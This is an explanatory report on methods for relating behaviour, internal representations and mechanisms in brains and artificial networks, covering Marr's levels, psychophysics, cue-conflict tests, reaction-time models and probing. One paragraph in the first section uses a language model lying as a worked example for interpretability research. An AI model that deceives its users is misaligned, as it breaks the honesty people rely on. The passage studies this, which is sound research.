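# Methods for relating behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms in brains and neural networks

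## What are these methods for, and what is a level of analysis?

Methods for relating behaviour, representations and mechanisms are experimental and mathematical techniques that researchers use to try to explain how a brain or an artificial neural network produces its behaviour. Both systems consist of many simple parts, called units in this report. In a brain, the units are neurons, cells that signal to one another across connections. In an artificial network, they are small arithmetic operations, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Researchers can observe the system's behaviour and often much of its units' activity, but how the units produce the behaviour is an open question.

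Knowing all of a system's parts and connections is not enough to explain its behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all of them and their connections. Yet Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that nobody can yet fully explain how that wiring produces the worm's behaviour. The same difficulty arises with artificial networks, even though their software specifies every connection.

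### Marr's three levels

"How does it work?" can mean several different questions. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated them into three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level concerns what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system computes it: which representations it uses (patterns that carry information about something) and which steps it applies to them. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

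Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds, because addition follows the rules of shopping. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a University of Edinburgh course note, lists these rules: an empty basket costs nothing (the rule of zero), the order of the goods doesn't affect the total (commutativity), nor does paying for them in two piles (associativity), and returning an item cancels its price (inverses). Multiplication would not work, because one free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

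At the algorithmic level, the register needs numerals to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them. With decimal numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9; with binary numerals, it carries when the sum exceeds 1. At the implementation level, either procedure can run on gears or silicon. Knowing only that the machine adds is not enough to work out which numerals it uses. A person may also list every gear without ever noticing that the machine adds.

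Commentators often omit the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, restore it with an example from eye movement. A group of brainstem cells receives signals that code the eye's velocity and sends out signals that code its position. The cells compute an integral, a running sum of velocity over time. They compute an integral rather than a product because the position of a real eye is itself the integral of its velocity. Explaining why the cells integrate therefore requires looking outside them, at the eye they control. Bechtel and Shagrir also warn against confusing Marr's levels with levels of size. Neurons make up circuits and circuits make up brain regions, but all three of Marr's questions can be asked about any of them.

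Two papers in 2024 proposed using the scheme in interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of artificial networks by what happens inside them. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, work through the example of a language model recalling facts. They define a fact as a triple (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). They can then state the computational problem exactly: given (S, R, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the missing entry, return the completed triple that belongs to a fixed set of facts. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of all attributes that go with France, all that go with "capital", and all that go with the pair, then returns the attribute with the highest combined score. Below the algorithm, Vilas and colleagues add a level for the basic operations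 from which a system builds its algorithms. Marr and Tomaso Poggio included this level in 1976, but later versions of the scheme left it out. In the recall example, the operation is a lookup, in which one list of numbers detects a pattern in the input and a partner list supplies the associated information. The implementation level covers the parts of the network that perform the lookup.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use deception as an example. The first question is what would count as lying for a language model and when lying succeeds. The second is how the model represents what is true, as distinct from what it is about to assert. The third is which parts of the model carry these representations. They found that interpretability research had concentrated on questions of the third kind and had largely neglected to define the behaviour.

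### Recordings from brains and networks

A neuron sends signals as spikes, which are brief, all-or-none electrical pulses. Electrodes in the tissue can record the spikes of single neurons with a precision of about a millisecond. Implanting electrodes takes surgery, so most such recordings come from animals, and the human ones come from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. It is fast enough to follow behaviour but locates sources poorly, especially deep ones. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but a volume that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the signal lags by seconds. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, argued that even combining the non-invasive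 methods would not resolve the small groups of cooperating neurons that he takes to carry information.

Researchers can inspect every part of an artificial network. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, so its activation is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The computer's memory holds every weight and activation, and an experimenter can copy or overwrite them there. The same input can produce the same activations every time, whereas a neuron's spikes differ between identical trials, as He and colleagues note. The main barrier to access is commercial, since a company may let researchers see only a model's answers.

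Networks arrange their units in layers, each of which takes input from the layers before it. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. The rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately.

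Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common tool for summarising thousands of simultaneous measurements. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 units while the system processes 500 pictures. Each picture is then a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per unit. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. If ten components account for 90 per cent of the variance, the researcher can summarise the activity for each picture with ten numbers instead of 1,000. The discarded 10 per cent may still matter, because PCA ranks directions by variance and behaviour may depend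 on a direction in which activity barely varies.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Most recordings give correlational evidence, meaning that some activity goes along with some behaviour. Buzsáki imagines a search for the brain sites of greed that finds three regions whose activity changes during a task. Changes in heart rate, breathing or muscle tension might have caused this activity, or the three regions might just reflect input from other regions. Causal evidence requires an intervention, in which the experimenter alters a part of the system and observes what follows.

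Interventions can test whether a part is necessary for a behaviour and whether activity in it is sufficient. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, which a lesion tests by removing or silencing the part. Activity in a part is sufficient if producing it brings about the behaviour. Swapping in activity from another input can show sufficiency without showing necessity, as He and colleagues observe, because the same behaviour might also come about by another route. Krakauer and colleagues add that showing both still falls well short of an explanation, since one can know which cells switch a behaviour on and off and still be unable to write the program that would make a robot perform it. They list verbs that published papers use to cover this gap, including "underlies", "mediates" and "plays a role in".

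The deeper difficulty is that several mechanisms can fit the same evidence, a problem called underdetermination. The entry on levels of analysis in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) gives an example. A person who keeps choosing the best of several gambles may be calculating the expected value of each, choosing the one that pays most in the most likely outcome, or imagining a few outcomes and averaging them. In many situations, all three methods would lead to the same choices.

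Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark, and one cue they use is that a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly sooner. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm in which signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres of graded length to a row of cells. Each cell responds only when both signals arrive together, so the position of the responding cell gives the direction of the sound. Experiments largely confirmed this in the barn owl, but Krakauer and colleagues report that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit. The same caution about inferring mechanisms from behaviour is now common in arguments about language models. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), an exchange over what such models can teach linguistics, several commentators insist that a match with human behaviour does not justify any conclusion about the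 steps or parts that produce it.

### Five gaps between a finding and a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes five places where research on both brains and neural networks tends to claim more than the evidence supports.

The choice of what to study can shape what a researcher concludes. A researcher who looks for interpretable neurons will find some, and may conclude that the behaviour is organised neuron by neuron. But in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, information about a task can still be decoded from the population after experimenters exclude every neuron that is individually selective for it. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat their choice of explanatory object, whether a neuron, a circuit or a whole population, as a hypothesis.

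The next question is whether the system uses the information, since information can be present without affecting what the system does. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

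An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. If experimenters abruptly silence one song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but the song recovers after they permanently destroy the region. The immediate breakdown therefore reflects the sudden disturbance to downstream circuits as much as the region's own function. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts partly compensate for it.

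Even a list of parts and their roles does not show how the parts are organised, meaning how their roles depend on one another. While mice waited to make a planned movement, silencing the relevant area in one hemisphere disturbed its activity, which quickly recovered. After silencing in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each hemisphere can evidently keep the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

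The last gap concerns what stays the same across systems. Some circuits in language models keep the same algorithm through training and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. An account of the algorithm would then hold more widely than an account of the components, which would describe only one model at one point in training. Such a result sends the researcher back to the choice of object, so Hu and colleagues describe a loop rather than a checklist. Measurement affects every step. For example, the result of swapping activity between inputs can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score they use. Hu and colleagues argue from well-chosen cases and do not test whether studies that follow their principles reach better explanations.

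### Where to start

Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should usually study behaviour before neurons. They repeat Marr's comparison of studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Neural data contain endless patterns, and researchers can't know which to pursue without analysing the task. Their best example is the owl, where Jeffress's algorithm led anatomists to look for fibres of graded length. They also cite a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to recover the known design of a microprocessor.

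Buzsáki wants to describe the brain's own activity first and derive the vocabulary for behaviour from that. In an essay he wrote in 2001 and published unchanged in 2020, he argues that words such as "attention" and "volition" are older than neuroscience, and that there is little guarantee that each corresponds to a separate brain mechanism. His example is theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus. His teacher Endre Grastyán studied cats and tied theta to orienting towards a stimulus, while Cornelius Vanderwolf studied rats and tied it to voluntary movement. They had given the same rhythm two nearly opposite meanings, perception and action.

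Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, recast the dispute as two questions, "What is a mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?" They doubt that anyone asks the second question without already suspecting an answer. Researchers would be unlikely to measure the graded fibres in an owl's brainstem, for instance, unless they suspected that the fibres were involved in hearing. They also say that Buzsáki criticises everyday terms, which psychologists have long since broken down into more specific concepts. Speech researchers, for example, study syllables and phonemes, which many kinds of evidence support.

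This is a good answer to a programme that starts from hardware alone. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about vocabulary, which still holds wherever nobody has broken the terms down. He and colleagues doubt that anyone has yet done this for "planning" or "deception" in language models. Interpretability has its own hardware-first school, which tries to study networks without prior theories. Vilas and colleagues object that choosing which component to examine and how to disturb it is already an assumption. They conclude that brain research overpromised with both the theory-first and hardware-first approaches and needs to use them together. Buzsáki himself agrees in his 2020 preface that setting theory against methods cannot be the right solution.

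### Unclear borders, and which method belongs where

The levels are harder to separate than the cash register example suggests. He and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks that rely on texture more than on shape. One could say that the network and a human both compute "which object is this?" using different algorithms, or that the network computes "which object has this texture?", in which case they differ at the computational level. The data don't determine which description to choose, so a claim that a network and a brain perform the same computation means little until its author specifies the computation.

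Sources also differ on where the algorithmic level ends and the implementation level begins. OECS assigns a network's architecture to the algorithmic level and the computer chips to implementation, whereas He and colleagues count units, attention heads and layers as implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, splits implementation into three levels. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports a proposal for an extra level above the algorithmic one, covering how an algorithm is chosen when time and memory are short. Some philosophers of science object to strict levels and prefer a single model of the mechanism, described in more or less detail.

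As a rough sorting of methods the scheme still works. That of He and colleagues runs approximately as follows:

- **Computational level:** observation of natural behaviour; controlled tests with simplified stimuli; mathematical models of the best possible solution to a task.
- **Algorithmic level:** tests for a candidate algorithm; decoders, which predict a property of the input or task from internal activity, and encoding models, which predict the activity; comparison of representations; PCA and related summaries.
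- **Implementation level:** localisation of a function; measurement of what single units respond to; lesions; swaps of activity; the tracing of circuits, the connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

Some methods span more than one level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that well-designed prompts mainly show what a language model can do, but can also give evidence about its algorithm. Causal abstraction formally links the algorithmic level to the implementation by checking whether interventions on a network have the effects that a simpler algorithm predicts.

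## What can behaviour alone show about what is inside?

Methods at the computational level need no access to a system's parts. The experimenter controls the input, records the response and reasons about what the system must be computing. These methods work for a person without implanted electrodes and for a commercial language model whose weights are secret. It is harder to settle whether behaviour can also reveal representations and processing steps, which psychologists were debating long before anyone tested a language model.

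### Psychophysics and ideal observers

Psychophysics measures how responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. The experimenter changes one property at a time and holds the rest constant. To find out how finely people judge height by eye, for example, the experimenter shows two bars in succession, one always 55 mm tall and the other slightly shorter or taller, and asks which was taller. As the height of the variable bar increases, the proportion of trials on which people choose it rises from 0 to 1, and this curve is called the psychometric function. The height at which people choose each bar equally often shows any bias. The threshold, here the extra height needed for people to choose the variable bar 84 per cent of the time, shows precision. If the noise in a person's estimates follows a bell curve, the threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of that noise, so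 the experimenter can measure internal noise from answers alone.

An ideal observer is a mathematical model of the best performance that the available information allows. Suppose a person looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb. Vision gives a height estimate of 50 mm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 54 mm with a variance of 4. If both estimates are unbiased, their noise is independent and bell-shaped, and all heights are equally likely in advance, the best estimate is an average that weights each sense by 1/variance. Vision gets a weight of (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 54 = 50.8 mm, and its variance is (1 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, lower than that of either sense. An observer who relied only on the more reliable sense would answer 50 mm with a variance of 1.

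Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this model in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*. Four people saw a virtual ridge in a mirror and felt it through force-feedback devices. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. The threshold for touch was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height, and the threshold for vision rose from 4 to 20 per cent as they added noise to the display. By the formula, the weight on vision should then fall from about 0.82 to 0.15. When they made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, the weights and the combined thresholds were close to the predictions. Because the noise level changed at random between trials, people must have set the weights during the one second that each ridge appeared.

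This is about as strong as behavioural evidence gets, because the single-sense measurements fixed the predictions in advance. It still reveals little about the algorithm. The brain might calculate variances, but Ernst and Banks point out that it need not. Suppose that each neuron in two populations, one visual and one for touch, responds most to a particular height. Noise flattens a population's response profile. Multiplying the two profiles point by point gives a peak closer to that of the sharper one, as the formula requires, without calculating a variance.

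Comparing a system with an ideal observer is just as useful when the system falls short. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gave conflicting cues to six vision-language models, which take both images and text. The models generally gave more weight to the more reliable cue, but their weightings changed with reliability only 11 to 82 per cent as steeply as the ideal observer's, and many answers copied the text. A robot-control network completed the instructed task on 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but on none when the scene's layout identified it, although an ideal observer would still have given the instruction some weight.

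### Shape against texture

Some judgements can't be averaged, since an animal is either a cat or an elephant. A cue-conflict test makes two cues point to different answers and records which one the system follows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and image classifiers sorted them into 16 categories. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image, and were trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

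The shape-bias score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, ignoring all others. People scored 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, scored 22.1 per cent. The same architecture scored 81 per cent after training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so the architecture alone did not determine the low score.

A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape without depending on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They removed one cue at a time instead. With texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its normal accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the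 pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent and a newer CNN, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent. ResNet-50 does differ from people, but its main weakness is its dependence on local shape.

The score doesn't show how often a network recognises shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They built a set of images with cleaner shape and texture cues, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49, or essentially no preference, on the new one.

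Whether newer networks favour shape or texture depends on their training. On Kim and colleagues' test, two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favour shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still favour texture on a small conflict dataset, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current vision-language models on seven other conflicts and collected answers from 54,122 people. When coarse structure and fine detail showed different objects, people followed the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 44.1 per cent of the time. When a printed word contradicted the pictured object, people named the object 67.5 per cent of the time, while models in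 the Qwen3.5 family ranged from 29.4 to 96.5 per cent. Four models they examined in detail switched almost completely to the word or the object when prompted to. Prompts had much less effect on which colour channel the models followed. A bias measured with one prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

### Predicting errors from the training task

We can also make predictions by asking why a system computes something. Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of buried seeds, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on stored food. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models, which are trained mainly to predict the next word of Internet text.

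By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). P(output) is how common the output is as text. It should not matter in deciphering a coded message, because only one output fits the input. But a network estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, so some wrong outputs keep a little probability, and the network can then choose one of them because it is more common as text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted more errors when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text.

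"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. On a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a sequence of words, it scored 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 scored 42 per cent on the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 per cent on a rare variant.

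These results rule out the possibility that GPT-4 reliably shifted each letter back by a fixed number of places, because a system that did so would do equally well on both kinds of message. They don't show which procedure GPT-4 used instead, and McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that the model calculates the two factors.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to write hidden reasoning before answering, showed the same pattern more weakly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that its accuracy on the cipher rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens on second letters, the rarer task. Two tasks can therefore differ in difficulty for a model even when its accuracy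 on both is near 100 per cent.

High accuracy makes newer models harder to test. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. The experiment did not vary how probable the answers were, so it does not show whether the effect persists. Testing for the effect at 99.3 per cent accuracy would require harder problems or counting reasoning tokens.

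### Serial and parallel processes with the same reaction times

In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a list of one to six digits and then decide, as fast as they could, whether a test digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time. Sternberg inferred that people search memory serially, comparing the test digit with one remembered digit at a time. The times rose equally steeply for "yes" and "no" answers, so he concluded that the search runs through the whole list even after finding a match. If it stopped at the match, it would cover only about half the list on average in "yes" trials, and the times for those trials would rise about half as steeply.

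The simplest parallel process does not fit the data. Suppose all comparisons start together and each takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 38 ms. On average, the last of six comparisons finishes after 38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or about 93 ms, whereas a serial search takes 6 × 38 = 228 ms.

James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that another parallel process fits perfectly. In this process, the comparisons share a fixed capacity. When k comparisons are unfinished, each runs at 1/k of full speed, so the remaining ones speed up whenever one finishes. The next comparison therefore always finishes after 38 ms on average, however many are running, and a list of n digits takes 38n ms on average. If the comparison times are exponentially distributed, the whole distribution of response times matches that of the serial search, so collecting more data from the same experiment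 would not distinguish the two.

A different experiment might distinguish serial from parallel processing by slowing each of two comparisons separately. In a serial process, the two delays add up. In a parallel process where both comparisons must finish, the slower one sets the total time, so slowing both adds less time than the sum of the delays. Townsend and others later developed formal tests of this kind, which assume that each change slows only the comparison it targets.

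Full distributions of response times can also separate processes that have similar averages. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) timed people searching for a tiny face among as many as 320,000 random black and white pixels. Average times rose roughly in line with image size for people and for three models that search in different ways, but the distributions had different shapes. A small network that does not remember where it has looked matched people most closely. But different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, as van Valkenhoef and colleagues accept, and Townsend's pair produces identical ones.

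### Anderson's argument about representations

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether mental images are like pictures or like descriptions in sentences. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not settle this, because an experiment can only test a representation together with the process that operates on it.

Suppose that in one theory, a system encodes a stimulus as a picture-like representation x, transforms it into T(x) and reads the response off the result. Let f translate every such representation into a different description, and let f⁻¹ reverse the translation. In a rival theory, the system stores f(x) instead of x and applies the process f(T(f⁻¹(·))), which translates the description back into x, applies T and translates the result forward again to give f(T(x)). If the last step is adjusted to read the same response off f(T(x)), the two theories predict the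 same response to every stimulus.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Anderson in 1979. One problem is that the rival theory contains the original process, with a translation before and after it. The translations may take time, so reaction times could distinguish the theories. Pylyshyn also wanted a model to use a fixed set of basic operations and go through the same steps as the mind, not just give the same answers. A process tailored to copy another theory's results explains less than one built from operations that also account for other tasks. Anderson accepted that physiological evidence could settle the question.

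The replies weaken the argument but do not refute it. They show that some rival accounts are more plausible than others, but they rely on added requirements about speed, simplicity and basic operations. Townsend's example shows that a rival account can sometimes meet the speed requirement too.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Anderson's rivals are deliberately constructed. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often ordinary neural networks become hard to tell apart in practice. They used a dataset in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. They tested twenty vision networks as candidate accounts of how people represent the objects.

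For each network, they took the activations in its final representational layer and fitted a matrix W that reweights and mixes the units so as to predict people's choices. The similarity S of two images is the inner product of their transformed activations (multiply them unit by unit and add up). The odd one out is most likely the image left over from the most similar pair. For images a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

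e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T)),

where T sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan fitted W to 4.5 million human judgements and set T so that simulated answers varied as much as human ones. Several networks then predicted people's choices almost as well as the variability allowed, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Next they generated artificial answers from one fitted network, fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted new ones best. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would pick the right network 5 per cent of the time. The procedure picked it less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than 50 per cent with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent even with 4.2 million.

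The errors were systematic, and the method often picked one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, when another had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable parameters did not help. The errors are largely due to the flexibility of W, which has a million entries for a layer of 1,000 units and can make quite different representations fit the same pattern of human choices. Networks whose representations changed most during fitting were harder to identify. Restricting W made it easier to identify the network that generated the data but made predictions of human choices worse, so a researcher who picks the method with the best predictions will tend to pick one that is bad at telling networks apart.

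The percentages apply to these 20 networks and this one task. The test was in one respect easier than a comparison with people, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate network is a human brain. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidates disagree, since they give the same answer to most randomly chosen photographs.

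## What information can be read out of a population, and is it used?

The same behaviour is compatible with many different representations, as Avitan and Golan's simulations showed. Recordings of a system's internal activity can rule some of these out. The most common way to analyse the recordings is to fit a decoder, or probe, which predicts a property of the input or task from the activity.

### Fitting and testing a decoder

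Suppose a researcher wants to know whether 1,000 units carry information about animals. She shows the system 500 pictures, half of them of animals, records every unit's activity for each picture, and labels each picture "animal" or "other". She fits a linear classifier to 400 of the pictures. Like a unit in a network, the classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, here the units' activity, plus a constant. It outputs "animal" if the total is above zero. She tests it on the other 100 pictures, where guessing would get about 50 right. If the classifier reliably does better, the activity carries information about animals, or about something that tends to accompany them in the pictures, such as grass.

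The separate test is essential because a classifier with 1,000 weights can nearly always fit 400 pictures perfectly, even if their labels are random. Many researchers also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to see how high the test score can get by chance.

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), James Haxby and colleagues used fMRI to scan six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, bottles, scissors, shoes and scrambled images. They measured the response of each voxel (a small block of tissue) in a region on the underside of the brain that is involved in recognising objects. They then split each person's data into two halves and averaged the response pattern for each category within each half. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from one half correlated better with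 the chair pattern from the other half than with the shoe pattern. They got 96 per cent of these comparisons right, where chance was 50 per cent. Accuracy hardly fell when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared, so the information was not confined to those voxels.

Picking the better-correlated pattern is a form of linear classification. If every pattern has a mean of zero and a length of one, the correlation between two patterns is their inner product. A new pattern x therefore matches stored pattern a better than stored pattern b when (a − b)·x > 0. The left side is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights a − b. Later studies mostly fitted the weights instead of subtracting one stored pattern from the other. Neuroscientists call this family of methods multi-voxel pattern analysis.

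Linear probing applies the same procedure to a network's activations instead of voxels. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used it on small transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The basic networks had two layers, each with one attention head, and produced the right closing bracket at least 98.2 per cent of the time when its partner was ten or more positions back. Sharma and colleagues then fitted probes to the residual stream to predict the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open. In the string ([{}]), the depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. In networks trained on harder strings, the predicted and true depths had a correlation of 0.67.

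### Weak decoders, strong decoders and control tasks

Researchers usually choose linear decoders because a unit in the next layer also computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear decoder can read a property, a downstream unit could read it in one step.

A linear decoder can miss information that a population carries. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and a picture shows an animal exactly when both are in the same state. Their states together determine whether the picture shows an animal, but a linear decoder, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Failing to decode a property linearly is therefore weak evidence that the population carries no information about it.

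A very flexible decoder may work out the answer itself. Activity in the retina contains all the visual information that a person uses to recognise a cat, so a powerful enough decoder could identify cats from it. Few neuroscientists would conclude that the retina represents cats, because the decoder would be doing processing that the brain mostly does after the retina.

With text, a decoder can also memorise. If "cat" is a noun every time it appears, a probe for parts of speech can learn a list of words and their labels without using any information about grammar. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined:

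selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both label parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy. If one scores 70 per cent on the control task and the other 92 per cent, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points, and the second result is much weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, had low selectivity. Probes of ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes of its second, but much less selective. A researcher going by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong layer as the better source of grammatical information.

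### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the system uses the information. One way to test this is to check whether the decoder's output predicts behaviour. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues did so in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018), using fMRI recordings of people looking at objects. A linear classifier draws a boundary between categories in the space of activity patterns. If the brain relies on a similar boundary, people should categorise an object faster the farther its pattern lies from the boundary. Distance predicted behaviour in only some of the areas where they could decode category, most strongly towards the front of the region that Haxby had studied. This is better evidence of use than decoding accuracy, but it is still correlational, because activity in an area might vary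 with how hard an object is to recognise without contributing to the decision.

With artificial networks, researchers can also control what the training task requires. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used training data in which a grammatical property, such as tense, never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property. Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with. In artificial tasks, probes even recovered properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

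### Removing the decoded direction

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether behaviour changes. A linear probe's weights form a vector w, which is a direction in activation space. To remove it from an activation x, the researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

Removing a linear probe's direction from the activity makes that probe give the same output for every input. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher keeps fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance. Removing any part of the activity may do damage, so a fair test compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

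Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this method to the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). Removing information about parts of speech badly damaged BERT's ability to fill in missing words, but removing information about where phrases begin and end did not. How well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much the model depended on it.

Later work has found the same mismatch between what can be decoded and what the network uses. When Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions from their harder bracket networks, accuracy did not fall. Blocking the attention head's access to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas blocking access to a random position lowered it by 0.014. In larger models the mismatch varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded the broader category a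 concept belongs to in four models, with accuracy from about 0.5 to 0.9, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

A removal test can wrongly suggest that a system does or does not use some information. If behaviour survives, the system may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, store it in a form that linear probes cannot read, or have used it before the point of removal. Sharma and colleagues found a hidden use of this kind by intervening on the vectors that the attention head compares to set its attention weights. The depth and distance directions helped determine those weights. If behaviour fails, the researcher may have deleted other information that shares the direction, such as word meaning along with part of speech.

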